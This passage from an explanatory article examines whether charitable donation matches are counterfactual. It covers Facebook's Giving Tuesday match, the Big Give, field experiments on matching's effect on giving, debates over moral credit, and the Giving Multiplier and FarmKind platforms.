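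How much an open match adds depends on the employer's budget. If the budget isn't fixed, an unclaimed dollar presumably stays with the company, and most donors will value that far less than a dollar at their chosen charity. If the budget is fixed and colleagues would use it up, the dollar goes to one of their charities instead. Even then, a donor whose charity is ten times as good as the typical alternative adds 90 cents' worth of good with each matched dollar. In the 2021 discussion of Kaufman's list, Luke Freeman suspected that many employers are somewhere in between and would lower the limit per employee if everyone used the match.

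Kaufman also advised people who want to do the most good not to offer an open match, because charities differ so much in effectiveness. Most of the money in an open match will go to charities that a donor with a strong view about charities thinks are worse than their own choice. This makes the match attractive to that donor, and it also makes the match a poor use of the matcher's money.

### Facebook's Giving Tuesday match

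From 2016 to 2021, Facebook ran an open match on Giving Tuesday, a day of charity appeals after Thanksgiving. Nearly any registered US charity was eligible. The matching money, some of it from the Gates Foundation in the early years, went to the charities whose donors gave first. In 2017 a group of effective altruists set up EA Giving Tuesday to claim as much of it as possible. The table combines the terms in the group's donor guide (EA Giving Tuesday, 2021) with the results in *EA Giving Tuesday will likely hibernate in 2022* (Jamer, 2022).

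| Year | Matching money available | Full match lasted | Given through the group | Matching money obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $900K | unclear | – | – |
| 2017 | $2M | 86 seconds | $379K | $48K |
| 2018 | $7M | 16 seconds | $719K | $469K |
| 2019 | $7M | 14 seconds at most | $1.1M | $563K |
| 2020 | $2M at 100%, $5M at 10% | 2 seconds | $1.6M | $412K |
| 2021 | $2M at 100%, $6M at 10% | – | $1.4M | $411K |

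Donors were certain to use up the money. On Giving Tuesday in 2018, people gave $125 million on Facebook, and the match could cover only $7 million. A gift made in time still brought its charity matching money, whereas a gift under a single-charity match that is sure to reach its cap brings no extra matching money. But Facebook's total didn't change, so the money came at the expense of whichever charity would have received it instead.

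Taking part was hard work. The group's retrospective, EA Giving Tuesday, says that in 2020 Facebook cut the limit on a single donation to about $2,500 half an hour before the start, as the organizers had predicted, so anyone giving $20,000 needed eight browser tabs. The group built a simulator so that donors could practice clicking. Facebook fully matched only the gifts it processed in the first two seconds, while the new 10% match lasted more than three hours.

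Over five years the group directed about $1.9 million to charities it considered highly effective. The gain was smaller, because the money would have done some good elsewhere. In a comment on Jamer's post, David Reinstein estimated that running the project for another year would bring effective charities about $243,000 they would not otherwise get. He assumed these charities were ten times as good as the ones that would lose out, which made the gain worth $219,000, against time costs of perhaps $25,000 to $60,000. The donors also competed with one another. By Reinstein's breakdown, they won about $275,000 of the $2 million full match in 2020, so if one of them had been too slow, there was perhaps a one in seven chance that the matching money would have gone to another donor in the group.

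The scheme ended when Meta, Facebook's parent company, changed the terms. Dalton Smith (2022) announced in *New Way to Support Nonprofits This Giving Season* that Meta would instead match monthly gifts once donors had made their second payment, up to $100 per donation and $7 million in all. phgubbins, Giving What We Can and Lewars (2023) explained in *EA Giving Tuesday Hibernation* that this was no longer worth organizing for. The limit per donor had previously been $20,000, and because Meta now matched only one of the two payments, the real rate was 50%. They also thought the matching had become more like a lottery, although a Meta spokesperson told The NonProfit Times, in *Meta Spending $7 Million To Stoke Recurring Donations*, that it was still first come, first served. The project was still dormant in November 2023.

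### The Big Give

In 2014 a commenter called Elizabeth suggested under GiveWell's 2011 post that Britain's Big Give worked similarly, with charities competing for a fixed sum. She proposed counting each matched pound as worth the difference in value between the chosen charity and the scheme's average charity. This is Kaufman's test with the average charity as the fallback. A GiveWell employee agreed that the structure resembled an employer match but was less inclined to change a donation because of it, since it was unclear how the scheme divided its money.

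In Big Give's main campaign, each charity now has its own pot of matching money, according to Big Give's terms for pledgers, so a donor to one charity doesn't take matching money from another during the campaign. Big Give's *Christmas Challenge* (2026) gives the example of a charity with £5,000 in pledges from its own supporters and £5,000 from a "Champion", an outside funder. The charity needs £10,000 in public donations to claim both. Only Big Give's emergency appeals use a shared pot, according to its page for Champions.

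The public's first £5,000 claims pledges, and the next £5,000 claims Champion money. If the public gives too little to claim all the pledges, pledgers owe only the matched share but may pay the rest. The *Campaign FAQs* of The Childhood Trust, one Champion, suggest that charities ask pledgers whether they would still pay an unclaimed pledge. The Champion's half more plausibly depends on public donations, and The Childhood Trust pays nothing until donations have used up the pledges. In 2025, 74% of charities in the Christmas Challenge reached their target, and losing one small gift would probably not have changed the matching money they received. At the others, the value of a matched pound depended on what the pledger or Champion did with unclaimed money.

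### Making the fallback use worse

A matcher can also pass the stricter test by choosing a bad fallback use. Guy Srinivasan, a donor to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), declared that he would spend any unclaimed matching money on partying. In 2011 he suggested that GiveWell look for donors willing to do the same and to promise publicly not to make up the difference later. In a milder case, described in the comments on Kaufman's post, a contributor to another nonprofit's matching fund planned to pay the pledge only in proportion to the campaign's success, and probably to save the rest.

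Kendal's third-party account for GiveWell matches could work the same way if unclaimed money went to a weaker charity. Kendal's example was United Way, a large federation of community charities, which a GiveWell donor might well value less. Only gifts larger than anything the donor had given in the past three years would count towards the match.

*A simple idea for making donation matching counterfactual* proposes an extreme version of the idea, in which a funder would lock cryptocurrency in a smart contract, a program that moves money automatically when certain conditions hold. The program would pay the charity if others matched the sum in time, and otherwise destroy the money by sending it to an address that nobody controls.

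Suppose the match is one-to-one and the public's gifts are entirely new money. The charity then receives twice the funder's stake if the plan succeeds and nothing if it fails, so the plan beats a direct gift only if the chance of success is above one in two. If only half of the public's money is new, the chance must be above two in three. If unclaimed money goes to a charity half as good, as Kendal's approach would allow, the threshold for entirely new money falls to one in three.

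A commenter pointed out that a funder with a second sum of the same size can wait and, if nobody else gives, donate it anonymously to meet the condition. The charity then receives everything the funder meant to give, whatever the public does. The proposer agreed and suggested identifying the donors, though a funder could still ask a friend to give.

Others objected to the pressure. One commenter said that the plan held a donation hostage, and that a funder who wants to persuade people should give unconditionally and explain why. The proposer answered that ordinary matches are more manipulative because they deceive people about cause and effect. Srinivasan had doubts about his own method, which he compared to threatening to hurt a kitten unless the world donates. Kaufman wanted matches to be truthful, but in *GiveWell Donation Matching* he wrote that it would probably be worse if GiveWell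 really had money that would go to waste unless people claimed it, because donors would then be rewarding funders for threatening to spend badly.

Karnofsky told Srinivasan that the party pledge sounded like extortion. He had a policy of ignoring such offers so that matchers would have nothing to gain from the threat. He thought the choice between responding and refusing was related to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory.

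In that problem, an open box contains $1,000, and a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would leave the open box behind. Because the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more, yet the people who take only the closed box get the million. Similarly, once a matcher has made the threat, giving saves the matching money, but a matcher who foresaw that donors would refuse would have had no reason to make the threat.

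This reasoning applies only to threats, and a bad fallback use isn't always a threat. If Srinivasan would have spent the money on a party anyway, his pledge offered the charity money it would not otherwise have received, and a donor who refused on principle would have turned down a true match. If he would have given it to the charity anyway, the pledge put that gift at risk to influence other people. The public sees the same announcement in both cases.

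## Whether matching raises more money and whether it misleads

GiveWell refused to run a match in 2011 for reasons of honesty, though Karnofsky assumed that a match would have raised more for its charities. Many fundraisers also assume that matching raises more, and some advise that a more generous match works even better. Field experiments only partly support these claims.

### The mail experiments

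*Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) reports an experiment with a liberal American civil liberties nonprofit. In August 2005 the nonprofit wrote to 50,083 past donors. A third of them, chosen at random, received an ordinary four-page appeal. The others received the same appeal with an extra paragraph and a reply card announcing that a fellow member would match their gift. Karlan and List randomly assigned each of these donors a match of $1, $2 or $3 for every $1 given.

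The match increased the share of people who gave by 22%, from about 1.8% to 2.2%, and the money raised per letter by 19%. The higher match ratios had no additional effect.

These figures count only what the recipients gave, so they show how little a matcher gets for the money. Suppose a mailing would raise $100 without a match. With a one-to-one match, the recipients give $119, so the matcher pays $119 to raise an extra $19 from them. With a three-to-one match, the matcher pays $357 for the same extra $19.

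The match raised revenue per letter by 55% in states that George W. Bush had won in 2004 but made little difference in other states. Karlan and List suggest that a donor's political surroundings affect the response. This influence may be specific to political charities.

Ben Kuhn reviewed seven field experiments and put the typical gain at around 20%, with a lot of uncertainty. The gain came from different sources in the two mail experiments he trusted most. Karlan and List's match brought in more donors but not larger gifts, while a smaller match for a Lutheran charity in Minnesota raised the average gift by about 40% but brought in no more donors. Matches may also reduce later giving. Karlan and List describe an experiment by Stephan Meier in which Zurich students gave more often when offered a 50% match, but those who had received a match gave less than the control group in the long run,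 though Kuhn had doubts about the statistics.

Karlan and List's control letter didn't mention a large donor, so their match could have worked simply by telling people that somebody else was giving. The Bavarian State Opera's mailing avoids this problem because every letter in the table below mentioned the same €60,000 donor. The figures come from Adena, Huck and Rasul's *Testing consumer theory* (2017), and the last column divides the public's gifts by the number of letters.

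| What the donor would do | Response | Average gift | Given per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give €60,000, no match | 3.5% | €132 | €4.62 |
| Add 50 cents per euro | 4.2% | €101 | €4.19 |
| Add €1 per euro | 4.2% | €92 | €3.85 |
| Add €1 per euro, for gifts above €50 | 4.3% | €98 | €4.18 |
| Add €20 to any gift | 4.7% | €69 | €3.27 |

Huck and Rasul concluded that a charity does best to announce the large gift without using it as a match. The fall in the average gift under the one-to-one match, from €132 to €92, is unlikely to be chance. But slightly more people responded to the match, and gifts varied widely in size, so the difference in money raised per letter is less certain. The announced gift raised 77 cents more per letter, and a rough calculation from the reported spread puts the standard error of that difference at about 80 cents. The opera's results can't rule out that a one-to-one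 match raises somewhat more than an announced gift, though they give no reason to expect it.

Operagoers are also an unusual group. Huck's overview, *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, describes an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan in which matching raised total giving by 37%. Huck attributes this to poor donors being much more sensitive to price.

### Why donors respond

A match lowers the price of getting a dollar to a charity, to 50 cents at one to one and 25 cents at three to one. Karlan and List's higher ratios didn't change what people gave, which suggests that the lower price wasn't what motivated them.

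The opera's donors did react to price. With the one-to-one match, which halved the price of getting a euro to the project, the project received an average of €185 per donor, matching money included, up from €132. Because this amount less than doubled, donors gave less of their own money than they did without the match.

Urgency doesn't explain the opera's results either. The letters offering a match set a four-week deadline and mentioned a unique opportunity, while the letter with the plain gift had no deadline. But the letters differed in more than the match and the deadline. The plain-gift letter also said that €60,000 was not enough to pay for the whole project, which may have made readers' own money seem more necessary.

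Another possibility is that donors trust the matcher to have checked the charity, a benefit Naik pointed to in 2011. *Intuitive Donating* (Horn and Karlan, 2018) cites a later experiment by Karlan and List, in which the Gates Foundation provided the match, as evidence that matches signal quality in this way.

Horn and Karlan's own experiment gives this less support. They tested one-line requests for $1 at the eBay checkout, across 38.9 million purchases in early 2011, and reported that matching increased giving. But two of their messages for the Indian education charity Pratham were identical except that one added the sentence "My gift will be matched by a major foundation." After adjustment for the week and the charity, these two messages drew gifts at almost the same rate. The positive result comes from a statistical model that also predicts fewer gifts for longer messages, and the match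 sentence added nine words. A message telling shoppers that the Hewlett Foundation had evaluated and supported Pratham's programs drew fewer gifts than the match message.

The price of giving therefore seems to matter less than the news that someone else is giving, at least among donors who aren't poor. If so, a charity could get most of the benefit of a match without promising to match donations.

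### What donors believe

A promise to double a gift misleads people only if they believe it. Kuhn tested whether they do in a small 2015 survey, which drew about 60 responses from a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach). He asked them to imagine matches run by Good Ventures, a Harvard student group and a friend, and to say how much more the charity would receive if they gave $10, with and without the match. About 38 of 57 people (67%) thought the match was fully real. The rest were split about evenly between thinking it partly real and thinking it illusory.

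He then asked how they would feel if they learned that the matcher would have given the money regardless. On a scale from 1 (not at all deceived) to 5 (very deceived), 21 of 58 chose 4 or 5, 25 chose 2 or 3, and 11 chose 1. Kuhn warned that the question was very leading. He also thought that asking everyone about all the cases had probably pushed people towards consistent answers, so that the survey showed what they would like to do on reflection rather than what they would do when they received a letter.

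The result is still hard to reconcile with the view that everybody knows matches are a formality. In the discussion of *FarmKind's Illusory Offer*, someone said they had never met a donor who complained of being misled. Kaufman replied that most donors never find out. He recalled that when he told colleagues their match at work was illusory, several were quite unhappy and called it fraud.

False beliefs about a match can also affect how much people give. In experiments reported in *Increasing Charitable Giving Using Subsidies* (Higgs, 2024), participants changed their donations when the chance of a match changed. Someone who wrongly believes a match is certain may therefore give a different amount than they would if they knew the truth.

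### Two donors and the same $2

Benjamin Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, argued that even a true match misleads. Suppose Alice offers to match the next $1 that anyone gives to a charity, and Bob gives $1. Neither would have given without the other, so each reasons that they caused the charity to receive $2. Together they claim credit for $4, but the charity received only $2.

Alice and Bob are both right about the counterfactual, since the charity would have received nothing without Alice's offer or without Bob's gift. Similarly, if a safe needs two keys, each keyholder can truthfully say that it would have stayed shut without them. But it is a mistake to add the two claims together or to treat either one as a share of the credit. Shares have to add up to $2, which presumably means $1 each.

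Hoffman thought the double claim also does practical harm. In his example, charity A does 3 units of good per dollar and charity B does 2. Carl and Denise would each give $1 to A, for a total of 6 units. B then persuades Carl to offer a match. Carl reasons that $2 for B does 4 units, more than the 3 his dollar would do at A, and Denise reasons the same way. Both switch to B, and the total falls to 4.

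But Denise makes her mistake before anyone adds up the claims. If she turns down the match, Carl's dollar goes back to A. Her dollar does 2 units of good at B, but it also moves Carl's dollar from A to B, which loses 1. Her gift is worth 1 unit at B and 3 at A. This calculation applies Kaufman's test of the fallback use, and it gives her the right answer without any rule for dividing credit. Hoffman's point about the advertising is stronger, since "double your impact" encourages donors to ignore where the matching money would otherwise go.

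Hoffman accepted that a match can help when both the matcher and the donor would otherwise have spent the money on themselves, but he suspected that gifts more often displace other gifts. A commenter replied that many people give on a whim and would not have donated the money elsewhere. The experiments above don't settle how often gifts displace other gifts, because they didn't track what people gave to other charities.

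In *Charitable Matching and Moral Credit*, the philosopher Daniel Nolan (2023) examines the same puzzle by comparing two cases. In one, Anandi and Boris each give $100 independently. In the other, Anandi offers to match a $100 donation and Boris makes one. The charity receives $200 both times, but in the second case each may feel responsible for some of the other's gift while still taking full credit for their own. Nolan thinks it more natural for them to split the credit equally. It is hard to see why either should deserve more credit than someone prepared to give $100 without prompting.

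Nolan also takes the inflated view to an absurd conclusion, much as Karnofsky did with his 50 million donors. Nolan imagines a charity, the Charity Multiplier, whose donors each give $100 and promise to match all the others. With 101 donors, each could claim $10,000 in matching money. Under the counterfactual test, each donor adds only $100, because the other 100 would still have each other to match if that donor dropped out.

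Nolan concludes that ordinary thinking about matching is probably confused, but that the practice may still be defensible. People who know that a match makes it easier for them to give have a reason to look for one, even if its appeal rests on a mistake. This is a better defense of donors who recognize the mistake than of charities that rely on donors not recognizing it.

### Giving Multiplier and FarmKind

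Some newer platforms use matching money to change where people give. In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, Caviola and Greene (2023) observed that most donors prefer a charity they feel attached to over one that experts recommend. They asked 895 Americans online how they would divide up to $100 between themselves and charity, and carried out one randomly chosen participant's decision. When people had to choose between their favorite charity and a highly effective one, 18% chose the effective one. When they could also split the gift equally, 52% did so. Average giving to the effective charity rose by 76%, from $8.23 to $14.51, while total giving did not change. Much of the gain comes from allowing people to split their gift, which real donors can already do, though Caviola and Greene think few would consider such a split on their own.

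In a separate experiment, 421 people could split their gift between their favorite charity and the effective charity, and some were also offered a match. The match rate was 5% if they gave everything to their favorite, 25% if they split the gift equally and 50% if they gave everything to the effective charity. The offer increased giving to the effective charity by 55%, from $17.77 to $27.47, again without a significant change in total giving. The match cost $3.73 per person and shifted $9.70 to the effective charity.

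Caviola and Greene built the website Giving Multiplier on these results. From its launch in November 2020 to the end of 2021, it raised more than $1.5 million, including over $1 million for recommended charities. Among donors who shared their data, 73% had not heard of the recommended charity they chose. Donors reported that 65% of the money went to recommended charities they would not have supported without the site, but there was no control group to test this.

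In 2021 Kaufman objected that the site misled its users. A person who splits $100 equally gets a 25% match, so each charity receives $62.50, and it looks as if the match has added $12.50 to both. But the favorite has received $62.50 from someone who had $100 to give. Kaufman found it simpler to say that the user gives $62.50 to the favorite and $37.50 to the recommended charity, which also gets the whole $25 match. The same holds for any split. If a fraction *s* of the gift goes to the recommended charity, the match rate is *s*/2, and for each dollar the user gives, the favorite receives

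(1 − *s*)(1 + *s*/2) = 1 − *s*/2 − *s*²/2

which is always less than a dollar. Kaufman also pointed out that the matching money was going to effective charities whether or not anyone used the site, since the site would donate any money left over after six months.

Caviola and Greene replied that users could see these amounts on the screen and that nobody had complained of feeling misled. They added a page explaining the system and a box donors must tick to confirm they understand the matching money is prepaid. In their own example, a donor who wants to support both the Make-A-Wish Foundation and The Humane League could give each $50 directly, or give the same $100 through the site and get $62.50 to each. The extra $25 would otherwise have gone to effective charities the donor had not picked.

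Both sides calculate correctly, but they make different assumptions about what the donor would have done without the match. The donor's favorite charity gains $12.50 if the donor would have split the gift anyway, and loses $37.50 if the donor would have given it the full $100. The site's own figures suggest that the second case is more common, because most of the money went to recommended charities that donors would not otherwise have supported. Those donors may have been happy with the trade, but their favorite charities probably did not gain from it.

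FarmKind launched a similar system in 2024. Kaufman compared its bonus to an offer from someone who has $30 set aside for their favorite charity. If you give $75 to your favorite charity and $75 to theirs, they will split the $30 evenly between the two. If you accept, you give $150 and each charity gets $90, but theirs would have received $30 anyway, so it gains $60.

FarmKind replied under Kaufman's post that money from the bonus fund really does go to the favorite charity, that it avoids the word "matching", and that it never promises the favorite more than the donor gives in total. It argued that drawing down the fund prompts supporters to refill it, just as buying a chicken that is already dead leads the shop to order more. FarmKind conceded that some people who skim the site will probably think they are increasing the total given to charity directly, but it considered this acceptable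 because it kept the explanation short. It also agreed that it was counting the same money twice when it told both groups of donors how much they had multiplied their impact, and said it would stop using specific numbers in that way.

One commenter suggested imagining an "OperaKind" that used the same methods to draw donors from your favorite charity to opera. Anyone who would find that site slippery has some reason to doubt that FarmKind's explanation is adequate.

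Others thought the criticism was correct but not very important. A commenter on Kaufman's 2021 post agreed with all of it but still wanted Giving Multiplier to have enough money to meet demand from new donors. On this view, the important thing is that people who had never heard of these charities now support them, and some will continue. Kaufman replied that this was not what donors believed they were getting, and he thought building an honest movement was more important than moving extra money in the short term. One possible compromise is to keep the split and drop the bonus, since the 76% gain in Caviola and Greene's experiments came from offering people a split with no match. A site that did this would lose whatever the bonus adds, including its value as an advertisement.

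Kaufman was more relaxed about joining a match that already exists. In *Participating in Donation Matching* (2016), he wrote that this was generally fine for individuals as a way of inviting others to give, so long as they are honest if asked whether the money would go to the charity anyway. In 2024 he still used employer matches, but wanted organizations in effective altruism to stop setting up matches.

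### Challenge gifts

Hoffman, Kuhn and others have looked for ways to use a large gift without these problems. Hoffman favored coordination matches for projects that really need a minimum sum. For other projects, the usual proposal is a challenge gift, which the large donor gives unconditionally. Nobody then has to guess what the large donor would have done otherwise, and the charity doesn't promise to double anyone's donation.

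The opera's letter announcing a plain €60,000 gift was close to this, and as far as the data can show, it raised at least as much as the matches. Karlan and List describe a smaller test by Daniel Rondeau and List, who sent 3,000 letters to supporters of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. An announced gift worked well and a one-to-one match less well, but the estimates were too imprecise for a firm conclusion. A commenter on Hoffman's post noted that the difference between the two was not statistically significant, and that the experiment could not have distinguished a 30% increase in donations from noise.

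In Kuhn's survey, people said they would give about as much to a challenge as to a match. The only large difference was in the Harvard group, and it came from one person who said they would give $5,000 to the match and nothing to the challenge. Kuhn called the results very weak evidence because all the donations were hypothetical.

The case for challenge gifts as a fundraising tool therefore depends heavily on one mailing to German operagoers, and the Kyrgyz result suggests that it may not hold for poorer donors. But a charity whose large donor will pay regardless only needs challenge gifts to do about as well as matches, and these experiments don't show that they do worse with donors like the opera's.
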